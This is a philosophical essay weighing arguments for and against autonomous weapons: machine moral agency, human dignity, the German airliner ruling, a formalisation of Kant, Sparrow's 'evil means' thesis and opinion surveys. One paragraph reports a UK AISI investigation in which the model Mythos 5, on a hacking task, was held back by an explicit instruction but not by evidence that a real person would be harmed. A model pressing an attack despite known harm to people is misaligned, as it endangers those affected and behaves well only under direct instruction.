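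The choice between the bad human and the good robot is easy because the example specifies which is which. In practice, people have to establish that a robot is good before trusting it and notice if it isn't, and human control is partly a means of doing both. MacIntosh's standard describes what everyone wants from control, but it doesn't include anything a reviewer could inspect.

One of MacIntosh's cases comes close to reversing the right-reasons argument. A small number of people in a room must be stopped to save a large number elsewhere. One could throw in a grenade, or move around the room at superhuman speed with a sack of shrapnel, pushing a piece into each person and choosing who is killed, who is maimed and who is only temporarily wounded. The injuries are the same either way, but MacIntosh finds the second method morally worse, because killing is less bad when it is random and undirected.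 An autonomous weapon that attacked targets of opportunity over a large open area could randomise the harm as the grenade does. Purves and colleagues regard it as the defect of such a weapon that no one has a reason for each death, but in MacIntosh's case this counts in its favour.

The reaction to the shrapnel is hard to dismiss, but it supports only some autonomous weapons. A machine that examines each person and selects a target is more like the man with the sack than the grenade. MacIntosh also assumes that everyone in the room is equally liable to attack, and says that the judgement reverses if they are not. If one man is a psychopath and another is unlikely to harm anyone in future, an attacker who knows this should choose between them carefully. The rule of distinction exists because the people in a war zone are usually not all alike. Choosing at random is acceptable only after someone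 has established that none of them is a civilian or a wounded soldier.

In an earlier article on law, MacIntosh set a higher standard for machines that choose their own behaviour. People should release them "into the wild" only when they can do the right things for the right reasons, at least in the settings where they will operate. For MacIntosh, a full moral agent must have ends, meaning goals of its own, and be able to choose an action because it is arguably right, justify it to others, and learn from its own and others' moral experience. This follows Immanuel Kant, who held that people must treat one another as beings with ends and obey only rules that all of them could will together.

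Having ends in the full sense also means caring about them. MacIntosh allows that a machine might not need feelings for some purposes, if it were built to avoid goals that conflict with other people's. But if the machine would not mind failing to reach its goals, nobody has to give way to it, and it has no claim to a say in the rules. MacIntosh also doubts that such a machine could be a full moral agent, and concludes that "a fully moral and legal agent must care".

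It is hard to hold both standards at once. A weapon that reliably did the right thing without caring about anything would satisfy "meaningful moral control" but not the demand that it act for the right reasons. MacIntosh also argues that no single participant in law or war has to master all of morality, and so might reconcile the standards by treating such a weapon as a subordinate part of a system in which people supply the reasons. On this view, which is close to Lin's, the constraints bind the people rather than the weapon.

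### Whether a machine could act for reasons

The right-reasons argument and the consequentialist inference both depend on the assumption that machines cannot act for moral reasons. In 2015 Purves and colleagues had in mind narrow systems that could not play chess or hold a conversation. In 2024 Madock called the assumption strictly incorrect because machines have reasons for their decisions, although these are hard to determine and unlike human reasons.

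Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, makes the most careful case that a machine could act for moral reasons without being conscious. On Semler's account, intentional action requires beliefs, desires and intentions, but these need not feel like anything. Believing that Switzerland is a country, for example, doesn't feel like anything. To respond to moral reasons, an agent must notice morally relevant facts, treat them as counting for or against an action, and change its decision accordingly. If a machine believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and therefore helps, Semler sees no grounds to deny that it acted for a moral reason or that it could deserve praise.

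Some critics answer that an agent has to feel the pull of a reason. Semler points out that people often decide from a more detached perspective, and that feelings such as fear can lead them astray. Purves and his co-authors raise the problem of codifiability, which Semler thinks is about how people program machines. Semler also thinks they never explain why a lack of consciousness would rule out moral agency. Semler's argument is about what is possible in principle and does not claim that any existing system qualifies.

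The UK AISI investigation suggests how a current model may fall short. An explicit instruction not to attack usually restrained Mythos 5, but evidence that a real person would be harmed had not, much like the soldier who spares the prisoner because an officer is watching. One model on one hacking task is thin evidence about machines in general. But the investigation shows that testers can study part of what acting for a reason involves by changing the facts that supply the reason and seeing whether the behaviour changes. They could require a weapon to pass such tests without settling whether it is conscious.

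If engineers built a machine that acted for moral reasons, the objection of Purves and colleagues would no longer hold. Neither would the inference that moral constraints do not apply to machines, because the constraints apply to moral agents. But armies want autonomous weapons partly because they can send them into danger without owing them anything. Madock warns that a machine capable of human-level moral reasoning would deserve full moral consideration, so deploying it would be like deploying a soldier and there would be no point in having it.

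Semler and MacIntosh together suggest a way out of this. A machine that reasoned morally without feeling anything might have duties but no interests, in which case sending it to be destroyed would wrong no one. This works only if Semler is right that moral agency does not require feeling. If MacIntosh is right that it does, a machine without feelings could never be fully bound by the constraints, and one with feelings would have a claim not to be sent to its destruction.

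## Human dignity as a rule about killing

Purves and colleagues object to autonomous weapons because of what the attacker lacks. A related objection is based on the dignity of the person attacked. Human dignity is the standing of every person that forbids treating them as a mere thing, and many opponents of these weapons think that a machine that selects and kills a person treats that person as a mere thing. Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, quotes Germany's statement to a 2014 UN meeting that even in war people "cannot be made simple objects of machine action".

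### Three senses of dignity

Kahn (2022) notes in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* that critics have called dignity a useless concept. It is at least ambiguous, because people on both sides of this dispute use the word in three senses that can lead to different judgments about the same attack.

One sense of human dignity comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that people must treat humanity "never simply as a means, but always at the same time as an end". The rule allows people to use one another, as a passenger uses a taxi driver, but forbids them to do so without regard for the other person's own ends. Ulgen (2017), in *Kantian Ethics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, explains that for Kant this dignity depends on the capacity to reason and act on moral rules, whether or not a person exercises it well. Enemy soldiers and war criminals therefore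 have it too.

Courts use a similar formula to restrain the state. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* explains that the constitution forbids public authorities from turning a person into a mere object. Authorities do this when their treatment calls into question the person's status as a conscious subject with rights, which judges must assess case by case.

The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher instead ties dignity to experience, arguing that an act violates a person's dignity by making them feel humiliated. A soldier killed by a missile in his sleep feels no humiliation, but he may still have been treated as a mere means or a mere object.

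### The dignity objection in premises

The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that people have a duty not to let autonomous systems start using lethal force without direct human supervision, even if the systems perform measurably better than humans. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, agreed that better performance would not settle the matter. He argued that a machine that is "bloodless and without morality or mortality" cannot do justice to the gravity of killing, and that a human must make a new decision each time. Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, also reports Heyns's arguments that a person facing a machine cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity, and that the people in whose name it kills lose some of their own dignity because they give up the chance to make a moral decision.

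Lim puts the objection in this form:

1. If an autonomous weapon kills someone, it kills that person disrespectfully.
2. If a killing is disrespectful, it is wrong.
3. So if an autonomous weapon kills someone, the killing is wrong.

"Disrespectfully" here means "in a way that violates dignity". The conclusion follows from the premises, but the opponents assume in the first premise what they need to show. The political scientist Michael Horowitz asks why being shot by a machine should be worse than being bludgeoned, set on fire or hit by a cruise missile.

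Asaro answers that the laws of war presuppose human combatants. Lim replies that this only restates the claim that the killer must be human. Opponents of autonomous weapons have to name something that people have and machines lack, and explain why a killing without it is disrespectful.

### The killer's feelings and the victim's

Emotion is the obvious candidate. Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn argued in 2013 that because robots feel nothing, they cannot understand what it is to make a sacrifice or how terrible it is to kill the wrong person. On this version of the first premise, a killing is disrespectful if the killer has no emotions.

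As with the right-reasons argument, human soldiers might not pass the test either. Lim points out that they differ in their capacity for such feelings, and that few have time to exercise it under fire. A defender could answer that the capacity is enough, because the sight of a child could still stop a veteran who usually kills without much feeling. Lim says the capacity alone can't be enough, but offers little argument for this.

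Emotions also cause mistakes. In July 2007 the gunner of an American helicopter in Iraq killed eleven unarmed people, including Reuters photojournalists, after mistaking a camera for a gun. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett suggests that the gunner's emotional state may have made a neutral object look threatening. This is a good reason to want fewer frightened people making such decisions, but it concerns accuracy more than respect, so someone can accept it and still think that killing without feeling is disrespectful.

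Finally, Lim argues that machines might come to have emotions. Different arrangements of neurons can produce fear, and a silicon system might produce it too, much as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. If so, the objection applies only to machines without feelings, and the ban would depend on technical progress, although Asaro wanted it regardless of such progress.

Birnbacher thinks that the killer's inner life is irrelevant, because whether a bomber has a crew is "a matter of indifference" to people threatened by its bombs. Lim rejects this reply, although it would help Lim's own case, and gives the example of *The Truman Show*, a film in which a man lives his whole life on a television set without knowing it. The man feels no humiliation, but the producers are still humiliating him. Lim's example seems right, and it shows that Birnbacher has answered only the version of the objection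 that concerns felt humiliation.

That version was already weak. Ulgen cites evidence that people in Yemen suffer greater psychological harm from the threat of machines than from the threat of soldiers. But in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) notes that the evidence concerns drones with human pilots, so it can't show that people dread autonomy, though it may show that they dread drones. Somebody under an incoming missile also can't know whether a human or a machine selected the target. MacIntosh even suggests that death by machine could be easier to face because it is more like death in a natural disaster, whereas a human killer could take pity and refuses to. MacIntosh admits that people may prefer a human in other cases, such as a dying person who would rather be killed by a loving spouse than by a euthanasia machine.

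### A property that all autonomous weapons share

Kahn sets a stricter test for a total ban based on dignity. Its supporters must find a property that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapons have, and that is always inconsistent with dignity.

The Harpy selects radars as targets, so the objection to a machine choosing a person to kill doesn't apply to it. The objection has to be narrowed to weapons that target people, which is roughly the class that the ICRC wants to prohibit.

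It is also hard to find a fault unique to these weapons. Heyns complains that a machine treats a person as "an object eligible for mechanized targeting". Heller replies that a bomber crew at 25,000 feet knows no more about the people below than a machine does, and that most American drone strikes have hit groups of unidentified men whose behaviour fitted a pattern. Infantry sometimes fire into an area without aiming at anyone in particular. Heller's other examples are less useful. One is the CAPTOR, a Cold War sea mine that launched a torpedo at any Soviet submarine whose sound it recognised. It was itself an autonomous weapon by the usual definition, so it can't show that non-autonomous weapons share the fault.

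Sharkey, who wants these weapons banned, accepts much of this. She concludes that autonomous weapons offend dignity in several ways but are not unique in doing so, and she advises opponents not to rely on dignity alone. But Kahn's demand for uniqueness may be too strict. If high-altitude bombing also treats people as mere objects, that is an objection to bombing and doesn't justify autonomous weapons. Opponents who argue this way must also condemn much of modern warfare, which few of them set out to do.

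Kahn focuses on the word "always". She imagines an officer in a just war who has to capture a position and believes that the only soldiers available would attack civilians. The officer also has autonomous weapons that distinguish civilians from combatants very accurately. Kahn thinks that dignity permits the officer to use the weapons, and requires it if capturing the position would also prevent large-scale assaults on the dignity of civilians. She thinks dignity would require this even if the officer had careful soldiers, provided the weapons were less likely than the soldiers to harm civilians.

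An opponent might reply that using the weapons expresses contempt. Kahn gives the example of a university that sends a robot to clear disease-carrying vermin out of a derelict building. Nobody minds that, but sending a similar machine against people seems to treat them like vermin. Kahn is willing to grant that this violates dignity, but argues that the weapons may still be the right choice. Torture, rape and slavery violate *basic* dignity because they damage a person's ability to lead a self-directed life. Kahn argues that failing to protect civilians also violates basic dignity, while expressing contempt for enemy combatants violates only *non-basic* dignity, so protecting civilians takes priority.

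Most of the argument depends on this ranking, which Kahn admits to asserting "rather dogmatically". The machine does end the combatant's self-directed life, so Kahn must be assuming that the killing is legitimate in itself and that the machine adds only an insult. Opponents deny that killing by a machine is legitimate. Kahn also treats dignity partly as something to protect as widely as possible, whereas a constraint forbids violating one person's dignity even to prevent worse violations by others. This objection applies least to the case of the undisciplined soldiers, because the officer would be answerable for sending them too.

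### When a disrespectful killing might be right

MacIntosh attacks Lim's second premise, even though it looks like a truism. Suppose Islamic State fighters are about to overrun a village whose only defence is an automatic sentry gun. MacIntosh thinks the villagers should obviously switch it on, even if being killed by a robot is undignified. Pain is also bad in itself, but anyone would grab a hot door handle to escape a burning building.

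In another case, somebody has to execute a person who has done monstrous things. A decent executioner would be harmed morally and psychologically, and perhaps suffer an indignity, so MacIntosh would rather have a machine do it. People who do such things may have given up any right to a dignified death at human hands.

The executioner case will persuade only those who accept capital punishment and think that people can forfeit their dignity, which Kant and the German court both deny. The village case is much stronger. If dignity is one consideration among others, the safety of the village can outweigh it, and the objection no longer supports a total ban. If dignity can never be outweighed, anyone who would switch on the sentry gun must deny that it violates the attackers' dignity. That denial is quite plausible, since the attackers chose to attack and can stop, but it implies that a killing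 is not disrespectful merely because a machine does it.

### The contract between combatants

Some defenders of the objection try to say, without relying on emotion, what is missing when a machine kills. They appeal to a reciprocal relationship between enemies, which a machine cannot enter.

In Ulgen's version, an army that sends machines protects its own soldiers while exposing the enemy's, which "creates a hierarchy of human dignity". Heller answers that armies have long used bombers, long-range missiles and snipers to keep their own soldiers safe. Requiring soldiers to take avoidable risks would also cause more deaths, many of them among people who never chose to fight. This reply seems decisive against a general duty to share risk, but it doesn't affect the Kantian idea Ulgen draws on elsewhere, that moral rules hold among beings who both make the rules and are bound by them.

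Skerker and colleagues build on a similar idea. They begin with the moral equality of combatants, the doctrine that soldiers on both sides may kill each other if they follow the rules, whichever side is in the right. They explain this doctrine as an implied contract. In their account, everyone has a duty to support just institutions, including foreign ones, that protect other people's rights. In war, soldiers fulfil this duty by giving up their right not to be targeted by enemy soldiers who follow the rules, and in exchange they gain permission to target those soldiers. This lets each side defend its people without wronging the other's troops.

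Skerker and colleagues argue that this kind of permission can pass only to a being that can have duties. Such a being must understand moral rules as moral, rather than as something like the rules of a game, and this requires appreciating what a life is worth to the person living it. People learn this from having plans of their own and knowing that they will die. A machine has no such plans or knowledge, so soldiers cannot give it permission to target them. An officer who has that permission cannot pass it on to the machine either, just as a client who shows confidential papers to an accountant hasn't allowed the accountant to send them to another firm. They conclude that every person an autonomous weapon targets is an illegitimate target, however accurately the weapon follows the laws of war.

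They consider a dilemma like the one facing the right-reasons argument. According to this dilemma, a crude weapon is only the officer's tool, but a weapon good enough to follow the laws of war must be a moral agent. Soldiers could then give it permission. They accept the point about crude weapons but deny that skill implies moral agency. Soldiers break the rules partly because they misidentify objects or react too slowly. A machine that made fewer such mistakes could follow the rules better than people do, even if it didn't understand them.

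That reply shows how a machine could be accurate without being a moral agent, but not that the machine, rather than the officer, does the targeting. The accountant's client would hardly object if the accountant used tax software, so the question is whether the weapon is more like the software or the other firm. Skerker and colleagues say that the weapon's "intermediate status" means the officer doesn't count as the one who targets, but they give no test for when a weapon reaches that status. Since they treat crude weapons as tools, their argument doesn't seem to apply to the Harpy or to the drones that struck Zaporizhzhia.

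On Skerker and colleagues' account, soldiers accept the rules of war because the rules benefit both sides and spare everyone needless suffering. But a soldier choosing rules in advance might well let enemy officers use a weapon that was unusually good at recognising surrender. He would only have to allow the officer to use the machine, without giving the machine any rights. The account also covers only volunteers. Skerker and colleagues set conscripts aside as needing a more complex argument, which leaves out many of the people who fight.

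They present the contract mainly as an explanation of why so many people find these weapons grotesque, and they don't claim that it rules the weapons out in every case. One of the three admits to being no more averse to death by robot than to death by terrorist.

### Whether the machine decides

Heller thinks the whole debate rests on the misleading claim that autonomous weapons "decide" to kill. The weapons carry out targeting rules that people wrote, so people made the decision to kill. In his view, critics who say machines make life-and-death decisions are treating them too much like people.

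Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that critics object to the machine filling a role that used to require human judgement, and need not think it decides as a person does. Writing a rule for a class of targets is different from judging, at the moment of attack, that a particular person should die. Soldiers who fire into a wood to make the enemy reveal himself may not know whom they will hit, but they understand what it means to hit somebody. Schwarz and Renic hold that "the act of killing is morally meaningful for humans only", and that Heller misses this by measuring people and machines against the same standard of technical performance.

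They are right that a person can object to the replacement without believing that machines have minds. Heller has a good answer to the objection that nobody decided. The remaining question is how closely a person must consider each death, and the law of war has never required a gunner who shells a wood to give each one much thought.

Schwarz and Renic use an example, for another purpose, that makes their own position harder to apply. In the US military's Project Maven, software suggests targets and a person approves them. Bloomberg reported that one operator could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. The operator described the work as "Accept, Accept, Accept". If respect for the target requires a person to grasp the weight of the decision, this arrangement probably fails to show it, even though a person technically makes every choice.

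### What engineers could build

If it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill at all, no rule programmed into it can fix that. A weapon that recognised every surrender and never hit a civilian would be as objectionable as one that made mistakes. Engineers could instead exclude people from the target profile, or require a person to approve each attack. They could also specify a minimum time for each approval and the evidence the operator must see. Testers could check both of these requirements, but nobody could check that the operator used the time to think about the person on the screen.

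If the wrong lies in how the target is treated, programmers might be able to code part of the rule. Kahn proposes that an action in a just war shows basic respect for dignity if and only if it is militarily necessary, distinguishes combatants from non-combatants, does not target non-combatants, and minimises incidental harm to them. A weapon meets this standard when it acts as a responsible combatant would, regardless of its internal workings, so reviewers could test it by its behaviour.

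Engineers could code some of these requirements more fully than others. Arkin's ethical governor searched for the release point that would do least harm to bystanders. Distinguishing combatants is a recognition problem, and any recogniser has difficulty with proxies and surrender. Military necessity depends on the course of the war, so a commander would have to judge it before launch.

Kahn's list also lacks an upper limit on civilian harm, which it only requires the attacker to minimise. An attack that killed a hundred civilians to destroy one radar would pass if it was militarily necessary and no gentler attack was available. A responsible combatant would surely refuse some attacks like this, so the comparison with such a combatant is more demanding than the list. Adding proportionality would supply the limit, but proportionality is the requirement that nobody knows how to specify. Under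 this conception of dignity, engineers could build in more or less the existing law of war. Dignity would explain why those rules matter but would not give engineers another rule to code.

### The hijacked airliner

The German court's ruling gives a more definite test, because the judges had to reach a verdict. Germany passed an Aviation Security Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a 2003 incident in which an armed man in a stolen aircraft threatened to crash into the European Central Bank in Frankfurt. The Act allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a plane if someone was going to use it to kill people and nothing else would stop it. Six people challenged the provision, arguing that they flew often and might be on board such a plane.

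The Federal Constitutional Court declared it void in 2006 on two grounds. The first was that the constitution did not let the armed forces use military weapons in such an emergency. The second was that shooting down the plane would violate the dignity of the passengers and crew. They are already helpless in the hijackers' hands, and the state would also be treating them as objects, since they would be "killed as a means to save others".

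The court rejected several arguments for an exception. Some people had argued that the passengers would die shortly anyway, but the court held that a life has the same protection however little of it remains. It also rejected the idea that passengers consent to being shot down when they board, calling it a preposterous fiction, and refused to count them as part of the weapon. The state has a duty to protect the people on the ground, but may use only constitutional means to do so.

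If only the hijackers are on board, however, shooting down the plane would not, in the court's view, make them mere objects, because they created the danger and can end it by turning away. Holding them to the consequences of their choices respects them as people who make choices. The provision was void for such a plane too, but only because of the constitutional limits on using the armed forces. The reasoning about dignity also supports the villagers with the sentry gun.

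The court was considering a human minister and a human pilot, and it found a violation because innocent passengers would be on board. On this reasoning, an autonomous interceptor would violate the passengers' dignity just as the pilot would. Whether it would also violate the hijackers' dignity depends on the separate argument about machines deciding to kill, which the court had no reason to consider.

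The court's use of the word "means" is unusual. The missile would save the people on the ground even if every passenger had parachuted to safety, so by the causal tests used for double effect, the passengers' deaths are a side effect. The judges seem to have meant more broadly that the state may not dispose of innocent people's lives for the benefit of others. In war, that principle would forbid any attack certain to kill civilians, but the rule of proportionality allows some of these attacks. The court avoided the conflict by limiting its ruling to deployments outside war.

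### Programming the ban on mere means

*A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) turns Kant's rule into conditions a program can check. Lindner and Bentzen had companion robots and self-driving cars in mind, and released the code as part of a software library. The user describes a situation as a causal model, then specifies the goal of each action and which people each action or consequence helps or harms.

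An action is permitted if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end. It treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals affects that person positively and none affects them negatively. Lindner and Bentzen offer two readings of "means":

- **Reading 1:** the action treats a person as a means if something it brings about affects that person and is also a cause of the goal.
- **Reading 2:** the action treats a person as a means if anything it directly causes affects that person, whether or not it helps to achieve the goal.

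In this system, an action counts as one of its own effects. One thing causes another if the second would not have happened without the first.

Lindner and Bentzen don't discuss the airliner, but their definitions are easy to apply to it. The action is shooting it down, and the goal is that the people on the ground survive. The passengers gain nothing from that goal, so they are not treated as ends on either reading. The verdict then depends on whether they are treated as means.

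| What the model lists as affecting the passengers | Reading 1 | Reading 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only their deaths, and they would otherwise live | permitted | forbidden |
| Only their deaths, and they would die anyway | permitted | permitted |
| The shooting itself | forbidden | forbidden |

In the first row, the deaths don't help to save anyone, so Reading 1 allows the shot, just as it allows diverting a trolley from five people to one. Reading 2 forbids it because the shot causes the deaths. In the second row, the passengers would die with or without the missile, so the shot doesn't cause their deaths and even Reading 2 allows it. The court rejected this argument about doomed passengers. Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge that their simple test of causation fails in such cases, such as when someone shoots a person who is already dying of poison. A programmer could make Reading 2 forbid the shot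 by replacing "the passengers die" with "the passengers die before noon".

The third row agrees with the court on both readings. If the shooting affects the passengers, then something that affects them is a cause of the rescue, and they are means. So the verdict depends on the reading only if the modeller has left the shooting off the list of things that affect the passengers. Lindner and Bentzen's examples don't settle whether to include it, because they list borrowing money on a false promise as affecting the lender, but don't list pulling the lever as affecting the man on the side track. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026), which formalises a different version of Kant's principle, criticises Lindner and Bentzen for resting moral evaluation on an informal and subjective notion of what affects whom.

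The program's result also differs from the court's when only hijackers are on board. If the model lists the shooting as affecting them, they count as means, and the goal does not benefit them, so the program forbids a shot that the court found compatible with their dignity. The same reasoning applies to a weapon that kills an enemy gunner to stop him firing, since it affects him to achieve its goal and does not benefit him. Taken literally, the principle would forbid nearly every deliberate attack on a person.

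Lindner and Bentzen notice the difficulty with self-defence and suggest that someone who fights off a would-be murderer should include a benefit to the murderer among their goals, such as keeping him out of jail. In another example, Bob gives Alice flowers only because her delight will please Celia, and the program forbids it. If Bob adds Alice's happiness to his goals, the program permits it, although he does the same thing. The definition doesn't take into account how large the benefit is or how much the agent cares about it. A weapons engineer could therefore add a small benefit for the enemy to the list of goals, and the program would approve attacks it had previously forbidden.

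A version of the rule for weapons would need to exempt people who have made themselves liable to attack. The court based its exemption on the hijackers' responsibility for the danger and their power to end it. Lindner and Bentzen's models represent who is affected and what causes what, but not who is responsible. The programmer would have to add responsibility to the models and find a way for the weapon to distinguish a gunner who is still fighting from one who has just given up.

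## Weapons forbidden because they degrade

The laws of war allow soldiers to attack an enemy gunner who is still firing, but not by every means. They may not poison him, blind him with a laser designed for the purpose, or shoot him with a bullet that expands inside his body, even if doing so would end the fight sooner and with fewer deaths. Such methods are held to be wrong whatever their results, and philosophers call them *mala in se*, Latin for "evils in themselves".

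Sparrow, the critic of the ethical governor, thinks autonomous weapons belong among the weapons forbidden because they degrade people. If he is right, better target recognition would not make them acceptable, just as better aim does not make poison gas acceptable.

### Pain, indiscriminate harm and insult

It isn't obvious why any weapon should be wrong in itself, since most can be used well or badly. One common answer is that some weapons cannot spare civilians. Sparrow rejects this answer in *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016), a reply to two critics. An army can lay anti-personnel mines around a base, in a marked, fenced field where no civilian will step on them. And if the forbidden weapons were simply those that break the rules of distinction and proportionality, those two rules would be enough without a separate category.

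Sparrow finds it more persuasive that some weapons are forbidden because they cause too much suffering. But he thinks this explanation also fails, because soldiers may lawfully use weapons that leave the enemy dying of burns, or mangled and bleeding in the mud.

The ban on mutilating corpses points to a different kind of wrong. Cutting up a dead soldier causes him no pain and endangers no civilians, yet it is a war crime. Most people would condemn it even if his family never found out. According to Sparrow, mutilation is wrong because it expresses profound disrespect for the dead man's humanity. A weapon could be degrading in the same sense, even if it is accurate and not especially painful.

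### Attacking the soldier and not the man

In *War and Massacre* (1972), Thomas Nagel proposed that hostile treatment of a person must be justified by something about that person that makes it appropriate. This principle might explain which weapons are forbidden because they degrade.

Nagel starts from the ordinary difference between fighting clean and fighting dirty. A candidate for office may be convinced, perhaps correctly, that his opponent would be a disaster. Blackmailing the opponent over his wife's alcoholism might well work, and so might flattening his supporters' tyres on election day. Besides being illegal and likely to backfire, these methods attack whatever is vulnerable instead of what the candidate objects to. Similarly, a passenger quarrelling with a taxi driver about the fare should not mock the driver's accent.

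This rests on an idea that Nagel admits is difficult to state. Anything a person intentionally does to someone else "must be aimed at him as a subject", and he should be able to recognise himself as its object. One test is whether the attacker could justify the act to the victim, not just to the world at large. A soldier with a bayonet could say "It's either you or me". But nobody could justify the bombing to the victims of Hiroshima by saying that their deaths were needed to give the Japanese government an incentive to surrender.

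In war the principle limits whom soldiers may attack. They may machine-gun a man who is throwing grenades at them, because that responds to the threat he presents, but they may not distract him by machine-gunning his wife and children, who are standing nearby. This case is like plan B, with a family in place of the two farmers. Nagel reaches the verdict by asking what threat the victims present, so he doesn't need to work out what would have happened if they had survived.

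The principle also limits what soldiers may do to each other. They may not shoot the enemy's medics, even if letting his wounded die would be efficient, because medical care meets needs that everyone has, and the conflict is with the enemy as a soldier, not as a human being. Nagel extends this to poison, starvation, infectious disease and weapons designed to maim or disfigure, which "attack the men, not the soldiers". A dum-dum bullet, which splays open, does much more harm than it takes to stop someone fighting. Nagel considers napalm and flamethrowers an atrocity in every circumstance he can imagine, because burns are more painful and disfiguring than any other wound.

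In a footnote, Nagel concedes that the distinction is hard to maintain. Ordinary bullets can kill, and "nothing is more permanent than that". If it is wrong to do a soldier more lasting harm than is needed to stop him, it is unclear why anyone may try to kill him rather than only use force that might kill him. A gas that briefly knocked people out would then look like an ideal weapon. Nagel suggests that restrictions on such a gas may have to rest on the danger of escalation and on the usefulness of keeping any limit that armies are willing to observe. He was writing two decades before the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 banned the use of such a gas as a method of warfare.

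Nagel also doubts that every situation has a permissible option. An absolute limit may become untenable if the alternative is terrible enough, but someone who breaks it still has no justification, so both courses may be wrong. A program would still have to produce an answer. Engineers could make it hold fire by default, but on Nagel's view they could not assume that this was right.

An autonomous weapon has no attitude towards the people it shoots, so applying the principle to it depends on whether someone else's attitude can take the place of the weapon's own. Nagel writes that hostility which is not aimed at the victim as a subject becomes "a purely bureaucratic operation". This fairly describes a weapon that compares a silhouette with a target profile. But a sentry gun that fired only at people who were firing at it would respond to exactly what made them dangerous, and in this respect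 it would be more selective than artillery, which armies use routinely.

### Killing by robot as an expression of contempt

Sparrow accepts that it often can. If the weapon is a tool, the relationship that matters is between the officer who launches it and the people it kills. Like Heller, Sparrow notes that people who fire long-range missiles or lay mines don't know whom they will kill either. If they can still respect their enemies, not knowing the victim's identity can't be what makes autonomous weapons disrespectful.

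Sparrow therefore turns to what the choice of weapon expresses. In another footnote, Nagel had argued that punching someone in the mouth for an insult seems appropriate because a punch is itself an insult in our culture, so convention helps settle what an absolute rule covers. Sparrow argues that convention also helps determine what counts as inhumane treatment of a prisoner or desecration of a corpse. What counts as mutilation may change over time, but the duty to treat the enemy's dead with respect is much less open to revision.

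According to Sparrow, most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone shows profound disrespect for the value of a human life. He concludes that this attitude is enough to justify a treaty banning autonomous weapons. In a manuscript version of the article, he writes more bluntly than in the published one that making people liable to death by robot is to "treat them like vermin". Kahn granted something similar but still thought the weapons could be the right choice.

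Defenders of the weapons object that the victim dies in the same way whether a Hellfire missile comes from an autonomous aircraft, a remotely piloted drone or a helicopter with a crew. Sparrow replies that this objection is inconsistent with treating the robot as only the means by which an officer kills, because the weapon the officer chose is then the robot rather than the Hellfire. This seems right, but it shows only that the whole machine could be a degrading means, not that it is one.

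Sparrow's argument relies on convention, and conventions change. Sparrow acknowledges that if the campaign for a ban fails, people may get used to killer robots, as they did to artillery and submarines, and the argument would then no longer hold. Yet Sparrow also writes that if the campaign succeeds, people will see it as having recognised truths that existed before the ban. The two claims are compatible if these truths depend on what people feel and not on the treaty, but that is a weaker sense of "evil in itself" than most people mean when they condemn poison gas.

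### How much a shared attitude counts

In *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves, two of the three philosophers behind the right-reasons argument, argue that the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is "illusory" and cannot support a moral distinction. They add that if sending soldiers would be permissible, and sending machines instead would probably kill fewer civilians, then sending the machines is consistent with respect as people intuitively understand it.

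The comparison with accepted weapons is effective against the complaint that nobody decides who dies, and Sparrow had already conceded much of it. It is less effective against the argument from convention. Two gestures can be almost identical physically even though only one is an insult, and the harmlessness of the other does not excuse it. Jenkins and Purves grant that public aversion to a technology counts against adopting it. But they don't think aversion should settle the matter without a sound moral distinction behind it, because public opinion is also swayed by things unconnected with right and wrong. The argument they later made with Skerker, based on the implied contract between combatants, does not depend on public attitudes.

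Requiring a sound reason behind every convention may be too strict. Suppose soldiers on one side believe the dead must lie facing east. If the other side's burial parties could easily arrange this and don't bother, they show contempt, even if the belief is unfounded. But if arranging it would keep them under fire for another hour, they may bury the dead as best they can. Respect for persons is the reason to observe the custom, but it is also a reason to save lives, which will usually matter more. Some conventions deserve no weight at all. For example, an army that thought it degrading to be killed by women would have no right to demand that its enemy send only men.

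On this view, revulsion at killer robots is a real but fairly weak reason against them, which saving enough civilian lives would outweigh. Sparrow's best response is that the ban on mutilating corpses is also partly conventional, yet it is not weak. Few people would let an army display severed heads, even if the sight might frighten the enemy into surrendering early. So the disagreement is about whether killing by robot is more like mutilating a corpse or more like burying it facing the wrong way. If people's attitudes help to decide that, then the content and depth of those attitudes matter.

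### What the surveys measure

The polling company Ipsos surveyed people in multiple countries about autonomous weapons for Human Rights Watch, which wants the weapons banned, and published the results in 2021. Ipsos explained what the weapons were and asked respondents whether they supported using them; 41.9 per cent were strongly opposed and 19.4 per cent somewhat opposed. When Ipsos asked the opponents for their reasons, 66.2 per cent of them, or about 41 per cent of the whole sample, agreed that the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill".

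Sparrow relied on an earlier survey of Americans, which the political scientist Charli Carpenter published in 2013. In that survey, 55 per cent of respondents opposed "robotic weapons that can independently make targeting and firing decisions" with no humans in the loop (39 per cent strongly and 16 per cent somewhat). The two surveys covered different populations and used different questions, so the difference between their results is not evidence that opposition grew.

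Carpenter's figures show that a small majority of Americans opposed the weapons, but not that they found them degrading. A person might oppose them because the software makes mistakes, because rich countries would gain an even greater advantage over poor ones, or out of general pacifism. The later survey included a question about reasons, and its result is more favourable to Sparrow. But "cross a moral line" may mean only that the respondent thinks the weapons are wrong, whether or not disrespect is the reason. And even if the 41 per cent figure does measure revulsion, it is hard to say whether that is enough to make a convention, since mutilating corpses would presumably attract far more opposition.

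Respondents did not have to choose, in either question, between a machine and a soldier who was more likely to kill civilians. Someone could sincerely oppose autonomous weapons and still prefer them in that case, as Kahn does. An experiment that varied the number of civilian deaths would better measure how much weight people give to the insult. Both surveys also came before AI-guided drones were common in Ukraine. If familiarity weakens revulsion, as Sparrow fears, figures from 2013 and 2021 may be a poor guide to attitudes in 2026.

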